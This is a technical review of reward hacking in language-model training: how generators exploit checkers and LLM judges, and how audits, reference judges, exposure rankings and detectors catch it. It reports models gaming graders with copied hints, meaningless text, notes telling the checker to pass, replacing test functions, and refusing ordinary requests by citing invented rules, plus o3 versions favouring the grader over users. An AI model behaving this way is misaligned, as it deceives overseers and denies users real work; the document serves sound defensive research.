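Moya and colleagues get the missing information from audits, which reveal the true labels of some accepted outputs. They use these labels to estimate k, the direction of weight change that makes exploits more likely. The simplest correction subtracts a multiple of k from each update. But satisfying outputs depend on the same weights, so the subtraction can make them less likely too.

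The team's projected correction avoids this by first removing the part of k that would affect the acceptance rate. If g is the direction that raises acceptance fastest, training follows

g − λ·[k − (g·k/|g|²)·g],

where λ sets the strength of the correction. Acceptance then grows as fast as it would have without the correction. Every accepted output is either satisfying or an exploit, so each point that the correction takes from exploits goes to satisfying outputs. If the correction is stronger than the reward's push towards exploits, exploits become less likely and satisfying outputs more likely.

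Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, giving a 12-digit answer. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right last pair, so a copied hint passed the checker despite being wrong. The team first fine-tuned the model on a mix of correct answers, copied hints and wrong answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 outputs each. The table gives averages over five runs on new prompts.

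| Training | Outputs audited | Accepted | Correct | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | – | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with simple correction | All accepted | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All accepted | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with simple correction | A quarter of accepted | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |
| GRPO with projected correction | A quarter of accepted | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

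Without audits, the policy learned to copy the hint almost every time. With either correction, it learned the task. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, and required only 72 audited labels per run with the projected correction. The acceptance rate was about 99% in every case, whether the policy had learned the task or almost never solved it.

The projection made less difference than the theory might suggest. When the team audited every accepted output, the projection was ahead early on, with 85% correct after five rounds compared with 66% for the simple correction. By the end, the simple correction was slightly ahead. The audited labels therefore seem to matter much more than exactly how they are used.

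Exploits were also unusually easy to find, because they made up more than half of the accepted outputs before GRPO began. In the three-type example, they start at 0.1% of all outputs, so a run of 320 outputs would have only a 27% chance of containing at least one. The correction has no effect until an audit finds an exploit, so rare exploits would need far more audits or a way to choose suspicious outputs to audit. The guarantee doesn't cover any kind of output that audits can never select.

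The theory assumes that the checker never rejects a correct output. If a real checker does, total correctness can fall even while exploits become rarer. The proofs also assume a fixed checker, fixed prompts and exact, continuous updates. The experiment still worked with ordinary sampled updates, but its checker was fixed and made no false rejects.

The audited labels must also be correct. If the auditor's errors are random, the projected correction still has the right direction but shrinks to J times its intended size, where J is calculated from the auditor's error rates. A strong language model with an FAR of 40% and an FRR of 5% would provide a little over half the intended correction. But if the auditor always passes the same indirect promises as the checker, its labels provide no correction against them, however many outputs it audits.

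## How generators learn to exploit the checker

To detect when a generator starts exploiting its checker, researchers need a second judge for comparison. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the usual design. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with six billion parameters as the "gold" judge. It labelled about 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a generator against a proxy and scored the results with the gold judge. A constraint checker is also a proxy in this sense, and the stronger model that provides its labels is its gold judge.

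The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold judge's score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, the gain in the gold score follows

- best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α describes how much the proxy helps at first, β describes how quickly its errors offset that gain, and each method has its own values for both. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

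The divergence of best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, so each further unit takes about 2.7 times as many drafts. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score would peak at a divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 drafts per prompt. Choosing from 16 drafts would already give 79% of the maximum gain. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because more training steps can always move the generator further. Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence.

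### When the checker inherits the labeller's blind spots

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, applied this design to language models as judges. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which scored the overall quality of responses from 0 to 9. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on about 164,000 of these scores. They trained the non-reasoning judges to output only the score. They first trained most of the reasoning judges to reproduce gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its score (distillation), then trained them further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, which mainly reduced malformed outputs.

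Each judge then supplied the reward for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO, with generators of four to eight billion parameters. By the end, nearly all the generators scored close to the maximum from the judge that trained them. The table shows how gpt-oss-120b rated them on new prompts. Agreement is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is chance.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's rating of the generator |
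|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | High at the end |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | High at the end |

Agreement doesn't predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while a 4B judge with slightly lower agreement than the 14B one seemed to succeed. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed exploitation and allowed a higher peak, but every generator trained against one eventually exploited it. With the 14B judge and a Llama generator, the team also tried four strengths of KL penalty, and none stopped the exploitation.

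Training against the distilled judges raised the gold score, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rapidly, but this success was misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama generator trained against the 4B judge and found the same strategy throughout. The generator refused ordinary requests, claimed that an invented rule forbade them, and added text praising the refusal as correct. In one published example, gpt-oss-120b accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal the top score. Its instructions already required it to mark down any output written to manipulate the judge, and further changes aimed at this strategy didn't help.

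The outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares models' responses, GPT-4.1 preferred this eight-billion-parameter generator to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which put it ahead of the much stronger Gemini 2.5. The two generators that started from Qwen models did less well. OpenAI developed both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show whether judges from other developers have the same weakness.

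A likely explanation is that distillation gave the small judges gpt-oss-120b's errors as well as its skill. A judge trained without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning makes errors that gpt-oss-120b does not, so text that exploits them gets a lower rating from gpt-oss-120b. A distilled judge shares gpt-oss-120b's errors, so text that exploits them gets a higher rating from both. The results for judges distilled from shorter reasoning fit this explanation, since generators trained against them got lower ratings from gpt-oss-120b.

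A company with a refund checker shouldn't measure the result with the same model that labelled the training data. If that model wrongly passes "we'll make sure you're not out of pocket", a generator that learns to write the phrase will appear to improve according to both the checker and that model. The company needs a reference judge with different weaknesses, and people who read some of the outputs.

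### Whether a checker should reason

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about reasoning. They studied mathematics, where a verifier compares the generator's final answer with an answer key. They used code to make this comparison first, then had a model judge the answers the code rejected, because code often fails to recognise a correct answer in an unfamiliar format.

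The team fine-tuned a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters on about 20,000 of its own judgements, keeping only those whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. Fine-tuning improved the verifier on a fixed test set, where its FRR on the answers that the code had rejected fell from 51% to 38%. The paper doesn't report the FAR, but about 17% of these answers were correct, which together with the reported precision implies an FAR of roughly 5% both before and after fine-tuning.

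The fine-tuned verifier did worse as a reward than the original. A generator trained with the original verifier averaged 57.3 on a set of mathematics tests, compared with 55.0 using code alone. With the fine-tuned verifier, the best score was 55.6. After about 450 steps, the training reward jumped while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The generator had learned to produce single symbols or long runs of meaningless text, which the verifier often accepted as answers. On a second dataset, the generator scored 55.5 with the fine-tuned verifier and 58.7 with code alone.

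Huang and colleagues then tested several verifiers on 13 kinds of nonsensical or manipulative answers to 471 problems. Fine-tuning had raised the acceptance rate for empty symbols from 24% to 30%, but lowered it for meaningless text from 21% to 11%. The original verifier therefore also had serious weaknesses, although no generator exploited them in training. The team suspects its generators weren't capable enough to find them.

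xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier, which outputs a verdict with no reasoning, was much harder to fool. It accepted at most about 1% of the answers in each of six main categories of attack. In a training run of about 550 steps, the reward it gave stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The team recommends discriminative verifiers on this evidence, and suggests that written reasoning gives a manipulative answer more chances to influence the verdict.

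The tasks are very different, which may explain why all of Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges failed. xVerify compares a short answer with a correct one, which leaves little room for persuasion, while the Qwen3 judges scored open-ended responses with nothing to compare them to. A refund checker falls between the two, since it has no answer key but its question is narrow. The xVerify result also comes from a single run, less than half as long as the longest run in Liu and colleagues' study.

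The studies of reasoning judges agree more than they seem to. The verifier that failed in mathematics had learned from its own reasoning, selected only by whether the verdict was right. The undistilled judges that failed on general quality had also learned only from verdicts. Neither study found that reasoning protects a judge when its training checks only the final verdict.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports a similar result in creative writing. The gold judge had been trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories and gave verdicts without reasoning, so smaller judges had no reasoning to copy. At every size, judges trained with GRPO to reason their way to the right verdict agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the generator trained against the verdict-only judge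 reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. Even within one reasoning judge's training run, higher accuracy did not reliably mean a better generator, since a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better one than a later version with 82.3%.

This comparison may favour verdict-only judges, because the gold judge was also verdict-only and came from the same Qwen3 family. When a different Qwen model compared 80 pairs of outputs, it chose the verdict-only output in 42, which is no better than chance. The evidence against choosing a checker by its accuracy on a fixed set is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either form of checker.

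### Finding the criteria that a generator exploits

A falling gold score reveals exploitation, but not which requirements the generator has stopped meeting. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traced exploitation to individual criteria. The study trained a seven-billion-parameter generator on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A verifier decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The study used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference panel.

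The team compared responses to the same questions every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly accepted if the verifier accepts it now but rejected it at the previous comparison. The exploitation rate is

(weight of newly accepted criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly accepted criteria).

If the verifier newly accepts 200 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 80 of them, the rate is 40%. This estimate is conservative because it counts only unanimous rejections.

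| Verifier | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise because the generator exploits the verifier more or because it makes fewer real improvements. Here the panel's reward levelled off while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing, so training was increasingly rewarding errors. The same problem appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the generator trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The one trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving at the end. Generators with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini in much the same way as the smaller one.

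GPT-5.4 sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by cause, and three kinds of error came up repeatedly.

- **Partial satisfaction (36%).** The criterion has several parts and the response meets only some of them.
- **Implied content (35%).** The verifier gives credit for something that the response never states.
- **Loose matching (29%).** The response makes a related claim, or just covers the right topic, instead of making the claim that the criterion requires.

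The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Splitting compound constraints before labelling should prevent many errors of the first kind. But most of these criteria require specific content, so a rule that forbids something may produce a different mix.

Running three frontier models at every comparison is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs only the generator. They put the criteria in the generator's prompt and had it write ten responses to each question. They then measured how probable the generator found those responses with and without the criteria in the prompt:

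gap = average log-probability per token without the criteria − average with them.

If the averages are −1.4 without the criteria and −1.0 with them, the gap is −0.4. As the generator learns to meet the criteria unprompted, the gap moves towards zero. In the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's reward, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training reward was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's reward had peaked.

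This signal is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues that the training record can't reveal exploits without outside information, because it uses the generator's own understanding of the criteria, which is outside information. If the generator and the verifier make the same error about a criterion, the gap can keep closing while exploitation grows. The signal also can't identify the bad outputs, so it is more useful for deciding when to stop than for diagnosing what went wrong.

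### When the checker is right but the text gets worse

Training can make responses worse overall even when the checker applies its criteria correctly. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the reference judges preferred the trained generator's response on 85.8% of questions when they had the criteria, but when they assessed overall quality without the criteria, they preferred the untrained generator's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

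The criteria probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was for correctness or things to avoid. The trained generator wrote longer responses with more claims, including more false ones. With a better verifier, overall quality fell less than half as much as with GPT-4o-mini, but the better verifier still couldn't penalise faults the criteria didn't cover. The evidence is correlational, because the team didn't train a generator on a more balanced set of criteria.

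In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an incomplete check. The task was to find a rule that explains why some trains travel east, such as "it carries a red car". The checking program tested only whether the answer labelled the given trains correctly, so it would also accept a list of the eastbound trains by name. The team trained one copy of a model with this program and another with a program that changed the trains' names before checking, so that lists of names failed. The first copy increasingly earned reward for answers that were not general rules, while the problem hardly appeared in the second.

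A generator can also satisfy a constraint checker without answering the request, as when a refund generator replies only "Thank you for your message". In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this problem using code to check every constraint, so checker mistakes are unlikely to be the cause. They trained five generators with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on requests with added constraints, then had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well the responses answered the requests. The table gives averages on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar constraints.

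| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.6% | 4.59 |

CALIF is the team's remedy, and it starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term is the same for every response. The reward for constraints covers the first term on the right, but nothing covers log p(y | x), which measures how natural the response would be as an answer to the request alone.

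Adding this probability to the reward fails because repetitive text is also highly probable. When the team tried it with the smallest generator, the average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. CALIF instead rewards a response if its average log-probability per token falls within a range. Before training, the generator answers each request once with the constraint and once without it. The average log-probabilities per token of these two answers, both calculated from the request alone, are the lower and upper limits, respectively.

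Suppose the limits are −1.8 and −1.2, and a response satisfies its only constraint. At −1.5 it falls inside the range and earns 1.1, the usual reward of 1 plus a bonus of 0.1. At −2.5 it earns 1, because it may not answer the request well. At −0.7 it earns nothing, because its probability is suspiciously high.

CALIF gives up more than half of the gain in constraint satisfaction to keep quality at its original level. A KL penalty was a worse compromise. For the smallest generator, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised satisfaction only from 22.2% to 23.0%, while CALIF raised it to 28.8% at about the same quality.

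CALIF would discourage a refund generator from sending empty replies, but it probably wouldn't correct a mistake by the checker. "We'll make sure you're not out of pocket" is a natural answer to a complaint, so its probability could easily fall within the range, and the generator would then get the bonus for an exploit.

### When exploitation doesn't appear

Exploitation isn't inevitable, and a faulty experiment can exaggerate it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training on a reward model made generators more convincing without making them more accurate. In one task, the generator was meant to read a long story, choose between two answers to a question about it and argue for its choice. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) re-examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story.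 The generator saw only the beginning, and in 86% to 88% of cases it needed the missing part to find the answer.

The reward model therefore couldn't recognise correct answers, and the generator could usually produce them only by guessing. The re-examination gave both models the full story, used a newer generator and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the exploitation disappeared.

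The missing text may not have been the only cause, however. When the re-examination removed that text again while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The re-examination also covered only one combination of task and reward model, and it didn't repeat the original study's tests with people. Even so, a refund checker and the generator both need to see the customer's message and any policy that affects the verdict.

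The same fault doesn't explain the results of Liu and colleagues, whose judges saw both the full request and the response. But other runs have succeeded, such as those with VerIF. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task where a program could calculate the true reward exactly. A language-model judge did no harm in that task because it still ranked the outputs correctly, but generators exploited two overly lenient verifiers by padding their answers.

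### Whether generators learn to aim at the grader

A generator can learn any of these exploits by trial and error, without any information about the checker. More worryingly, training might teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and provide it, even when users want something else. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more often.

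That result comes from one run of one model, but a more general theory suggests when to expect the same tendency elsewhere. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues model how traits spread during reinforcement learning. They predict that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. If they are right, a generator trained only on the refund constraint is more likely to learn a specific phrase that scores well, while one trained against hundreds of different checkers would benefit more from learning to seek high scores from graders in general.

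## Testing and repairing the checker before and during training

A generator learns to exploit a flaw in its checker only if it writes the flawed text and the checker accepts it. Developers can measure how often each happens before training and repair the most dangerous flaws first. They also need to watch for exploits during training, because the generator may find patterns nobody thought to test, and developers can't detect them from the training record alone.

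### Ranking flaws by exposure

A flawed pattern's exposure is the share of the generator's outputs that contain the pattern, multiplied by the share of those outputs that the checker accepts. The developers of a refund checker can measure this exposure in five steps.

1. Collect flawed replies of many kinds. Some should be degenerate, such as a single symbol, a repeated phrase or a note telling the checker to pass the reply. Others should be near misses, such as an indirect promise of money.
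2. Write each pattern into replies to several hundred complaints, and measure the FAR for each pattern separately.
3. Have the starting generator write several thousand replies to the training prompts, and count how often each pattern appears.
4. Multiply the two rates and rank the patterns.
5. Repair the checker for the patterns at the top of the list, then measure again.

The audit should cover useless replies, such as empty ones, as well as violations, because the generator shouldn't earn a reward for either.

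Suppose each training step uses 256 replies. If 2% of them say "we'll put this right financially" and the checker accepts 60% of those, it rewards the phrase 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 = 3.1 times per step on average. If another 0.5% falsely claim that a manager has approved a refund and the checker accepts 90% of those, it rewards that claim only 1.2 times. A list sorted by FAR would put the false claim first, even though the checker rewards the vague promise nearly three times as often.

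If a pattern never appears in 4,000 replies, its true rate is probably below 0.075%. It would then receive at most 0.19 rewards per step on average, even if the checker always accepted it.

### Evidence from 36 training runs

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether exposure predicts which flaw a generator exploits first. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. They audited 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept as correct, such as the words "Thought process:" or a lone "{".

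Without intervention, the generator wrote only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses. The team therefore added them to the generator's fine-tuning data, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting generators, so that the same pattern was common in one and rare in another. A pattern counted as exploited once the share of wrong but accepted answers of that kind had risen by five percentage points in two successive tests.

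The generator exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges in total. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, the highest FAR in 6 and the highest production rate in 2. In the main runs, the generator never exploited a pattern that had started with fewer than 1.92 rewards a step, and it exploited patterns with higher exposure sooner. The study's fitted formula predicts that it would start exploiting a pattern earning 3.1 rewards a step after about 90 steps, give or take a factor of two.

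FAR alone still separated exploited patterns from the rest well, with an AUROC of 0.94 in the core runs, compared with 0.97 for exposure. Overall accuracy did not help predict exploitation. The judges included both the original and fine-tuned versions of the mathematics verifier that had done worse as a reward after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned version was more accurate on the generator's ordinary answers (98% against 93%), but it accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the generator exploited the fine-tuned version in all three runs and the original in one.

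The planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than a developer would expect to find by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore ran six more tests with only two patterns, in 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure favored one pattern and either FAR or the production rate favored the other, and exposure was correct in all six tests.

Repairing only the top pattern did little to delay exploitation. In four further runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, and in three of them exposure correctly predicted which of the remaining patterns would be exploited first. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern that had originally come first, another pattern began increasing rapidly only 10 or 20 steps later than the original had. Developers should therefore also repair the patterns further down the list.

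Patterns with low exposure can also become dominant later. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern had replaced the first by step 300, though it started at only 0.9 to 1.5 rewards a step. The judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first, so it spread once the first filled most of the outputs. The false claim about a manager, with its FAR of 90%, would pose a similar risk in a long training run.

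### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

Exploitation occurred in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the untrained generator had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It occurred in none of the 12 runs on easy problems, which the generator had solved five to seven times.

If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

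Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. The formula gives 1.9 for the hard problems and 0.7 for the easy ones, so an accepted exploit moved the generator about 2.6 times as far on a hard problem as on an easy one. Most of this difference comes from subtracting the group's mean, which gives an accepted answer 0.80 on a hard problem and 0.36 on an easy one. Dividing by the standard deviation adds only a small part.

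Rejected exploits matter too. Averaged over both verdicts, the advantage of a pattern is roughly

(FAR − q)/√(q(1 − q)).

A pattern's average advantage is positive only when the checker accepts the pattern more often than it accepts the generator's other outputs. The vague promise, with its FAR of 60%, would average +1.0 on prompts where the checker accepts 20% of replies, but −0.1 where it accepts 64%. A repair therefore only has to bring the FAR below the acceptance rate on the hardest prompts in training.

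In the running example, the checker accepts 78% of replies, so most complaints resemble the easy problems. Messages from furious customers demanding refunds may be more like the hard ones. Developers should audit those messages separately, because an average over all complaints would hide how well the checker handles them.

### What the exposure audit can miss

The study used one small generator, one subject and patterns that the team had listed in advance and planted. The 12 runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned generators, so they provide less independent evidence than 12 runs from separate generators would. A stronger generator could discover patterns that nobody has listed. A few lines of code can detect a lone "{", but near misses are harder to count because someone has to judge whether a reply hints at money.

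A verifier can also be tested without a generator. Before their training runs, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote sets of test texts that were faithful, partly right, padded with irrelevant reasons or otherwise flawed. They measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two texts, counting a tie as half an error, and whether it scored texts too high or too low on average.

Both numbers were needed to predict what would happen. A lenient verifier that couldn't detect padding preferred the worse text 21% of the time, and the generator learned to pad. A verifier with heavy random noise was wrong more often, at 31%, but the noise only weakened learning. A verifier that checked only the final decision was wrong 50% of the time, no better than chance. It soon gave every output full marks, so the generator learned nothing from 137 of 150 training steps. The severity of the damage varied too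 much between settings to predict, so the check is better at identifying the type of failure than its severity.

### Monitoring with a reference judge

During training, developers need a measurement that the reward doesn't influence. A workable routine has four parts.

1. Set aside about 300 prompts that training never uses, and keep them fixed.
2. At each checkpoint, have the generator answer them. Score the answers with the checker and with a reference judge from another model family.
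3. Have people read some of the answers.
4. Plot the pass rates together and stop according to a rule written before training.

Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 fixed prompts in this way with their reference panel. The panel's members had F1 scores of 79% to 81% against human graders, averaged over the two verdicts. People agree with one another about as well on such tasks. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, also recommends scoring outputs twice, because a policy that has really improved should score well with judges it never trained against.

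A reference judge can still share the checker's errors, as with the invented-rule refusals that fooled several strong judges. People should therefore read the replies that only the checker accepts, and a random sample of those that both the checker and the reference judge accept. If they find no violations in a sample of 60, violations probably make up less than 5% of the replies that both accept.

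The stopping rule has to allow for sampling noise. Suppose the checker passes 97% of 300 replies, the reference judge passes 87%, and the checker passes every reply that the judge passes. The gap is 10 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.4 points. A reasonable rule would stop training if, at two checkpoints in a row, the gap is more than five points larger than at the start, or if the reference judge's pass rate hasn't improved for four checkpoints. Measuring growth since the start keeps the checker's original errors from triggering the rule. Developers then go back to the checkpoint that the reference judge rated highest and test it on new prompts, because the highest score among many checkpoints is partly due to luck.

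It helps to fix the rule in advance because the checker's score usually keeps rising during exploitation, which makes it tempting to continue.

### Retraining on the generator's current outputs

The most direct repair is to have people label a sample of the generator's latest replies, particularly those on which the two judges disagree. Developers then fine-tune the checker on these and the original examples together, so that it doesn't forget older kinds of violation. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls regular human feedback on new outputs the standard remedy for exploited reward models, though a slow and costly one. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which each further round helped less.

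Retraining can correct only the errors that the labellers recognise, and it can make the checker too strict. After seeing hundreds of violations that contain "out of pocket", a checker may reject "I'm sorry this left you out of pocket", which promises nothing. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes a safeguard for the automatic tests that grade AI agents. After each change, the workflow reruns outputs already known to be legitimate and has a model attempt the task again from scratch, to confirm that legitimate solutions still pass. Developers of a refund checker can rescore replies that people have approved, along with new replies that use the phrase harmlessly, and check whether the FRR has risen.

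### Adding a rule

Some exploits are easier to block with an added check than to teach the checker to recognize. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents that use simulated phone apps. Its verifier uses code to check exact details, such as which email the agent answered, and a language model to judge free text, such as the wording of a message. When the team used this verifier as a reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with strings that looked like complicated code. The messages contained no information for the user, but the language model accepted them. The team added a style check to every task and saw no further exploitation in its follow-up experiments.

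The rule worked because it covered a whole class of text that no honest answer needed. Banning the phrase "out of pocket" would be much weaker, since the generator could switch to "you won't lose a penny". Rules work well against degenerate outputs, but teaching the checker to catch near misses usually requires new labels.

Froger and colleagues also tested their verifier by altering correct actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict. They warn that such tests "only catch anticipated behaviors", so they added 450 human-labelled records of real agents' attempts. The verifier matched the human labels on 98% of them. A language model that judged everything on its own matched only 72%, mostly because it was too lenient.

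### Combining several judges

Averaging several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but judges with correlated errors add little, as with repeated votes. If the correlation is 0.6, averaging five judges reduces the error variance by 32%, and no number of judges can reduce it by more than 40%.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds how much an optimiser can gain from the remaining errors. If a system picks the highest-scoring of K drafts, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v log K) on average, where v is the variance of the judges' average error. This assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, and that the judges don't score too high on average. With 16 drafts and a variance of 1 for each judge's error, the limit is 2.4 for one judge and 1.9 for the five correlated ones.

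Disagreement among the judges can't reveal errors they all share. If every judge overrates reassuring replies by one point, the scores are the same as if those replies really were one point better, so no analysis of the scores can distinguish the two cases. Afrin and Shihab report that ensembles often reduced exploitation in earlier experiments, especially when their members were pretrained separately, but didn't remove errors common to all members.

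Combining judges can also make results worse. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a generator with the lower of two reward models' scores, its responses grew longer, and other judges rated them worse than those of a generator trained with a single reward model.

### Auditing often during training

The same study tested audits that affect the reward. The generator was a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, and a small reward model normally scored its outputs. Two larger reward models audited some of them. An audited output received the larger models' average score, minus a penalty if the small model had overrated it by too much. Wang's team varied the audit rate and adjusted the penalty so that the product of the two stayed constant. Two Gemma 4 models with no role in training then compared the generator's responses from before and after training.

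| Reward during training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| No audits | 66.6% |
| Random audits of 2%, very large fines | 67.2% |
| Random audits of 5%, large fines | 70.8% |
| Random audits of 20%, small fines | 71.4% |
| Audits when two small reward models disagreed | 73.1% |
| Lower score of two small reward models | 61.4% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |

Frequent audits with small penalties worked better than rare audits with large ones. One reason is that a huge penalty lets a single output dominate an update in the team's algorithm, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. GRPO does, so a huge penalty there would probably make the other outputs in the group look almost equally good instead.

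Targeted audits won the most comparisons, but they checked 8.2% of outputs instead of the planned 5%, and the benefit per audit was about the same as for random audits. There was also weak evidence that the generator learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit, which is impossible with random audits.

Auditing 20% of outputs over 600 training steps meant about 61,000 checks, so a stronger model has to do most of them. Once that model's scores affect the reward, they are no longer an independent measure, so the developers need a separate reference judge to monitor the run.

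### Penalising or discarding flagged outputs

Developers can also run a second detector that looks only for exploitation. Researchers compared two uses of such a detector while training Qwen3-4B on programming problems, where a loophole let the model replace the function that tested its code. Without a detector, the model learned to exploit the loophole on 79% of test problems. With a detector, they either subtracted a penalty from the rewards of flagged outputs or left them out of the update, with three runs for each detector.

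Penalizing flagged outputs and discarding them both nearly eliminated exploitation when the detector was perfect, and the generators solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. With imperfect detectors, penalties prevented exploitation more reliably. Exploits made up more than 20% of outputs in only one run with penalties, compared with four runs with discarding. But penalties also hurt programming ability slightly more, because they applied to legitimate solutions that the detector had flagged by mistake.

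Accuracy didn't predict success here either. A simple classifier that read the generator's internal activity was right about 80% of the time during training, and penalties based on it stopped exploitation in all three runs. A detector that made random errors only 10% of the time failed in one run in three. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of exploits, and penalties based on it also worked.

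The failed run shows how large a penalty has to be. A successful exploit earned 3.5 points, an honest failure earned 0.5, and the penalty was 3. With 90% of exploits caught, the average exploit earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, so it still paid better than failing honestly. If an undetected exploit earns R, an honest failure earns r and the detector catches a share h of exploits, the penalty must be larger than

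(R − r)/h,

which here is 3.3. Larger penalties also make every false alarm more costly.

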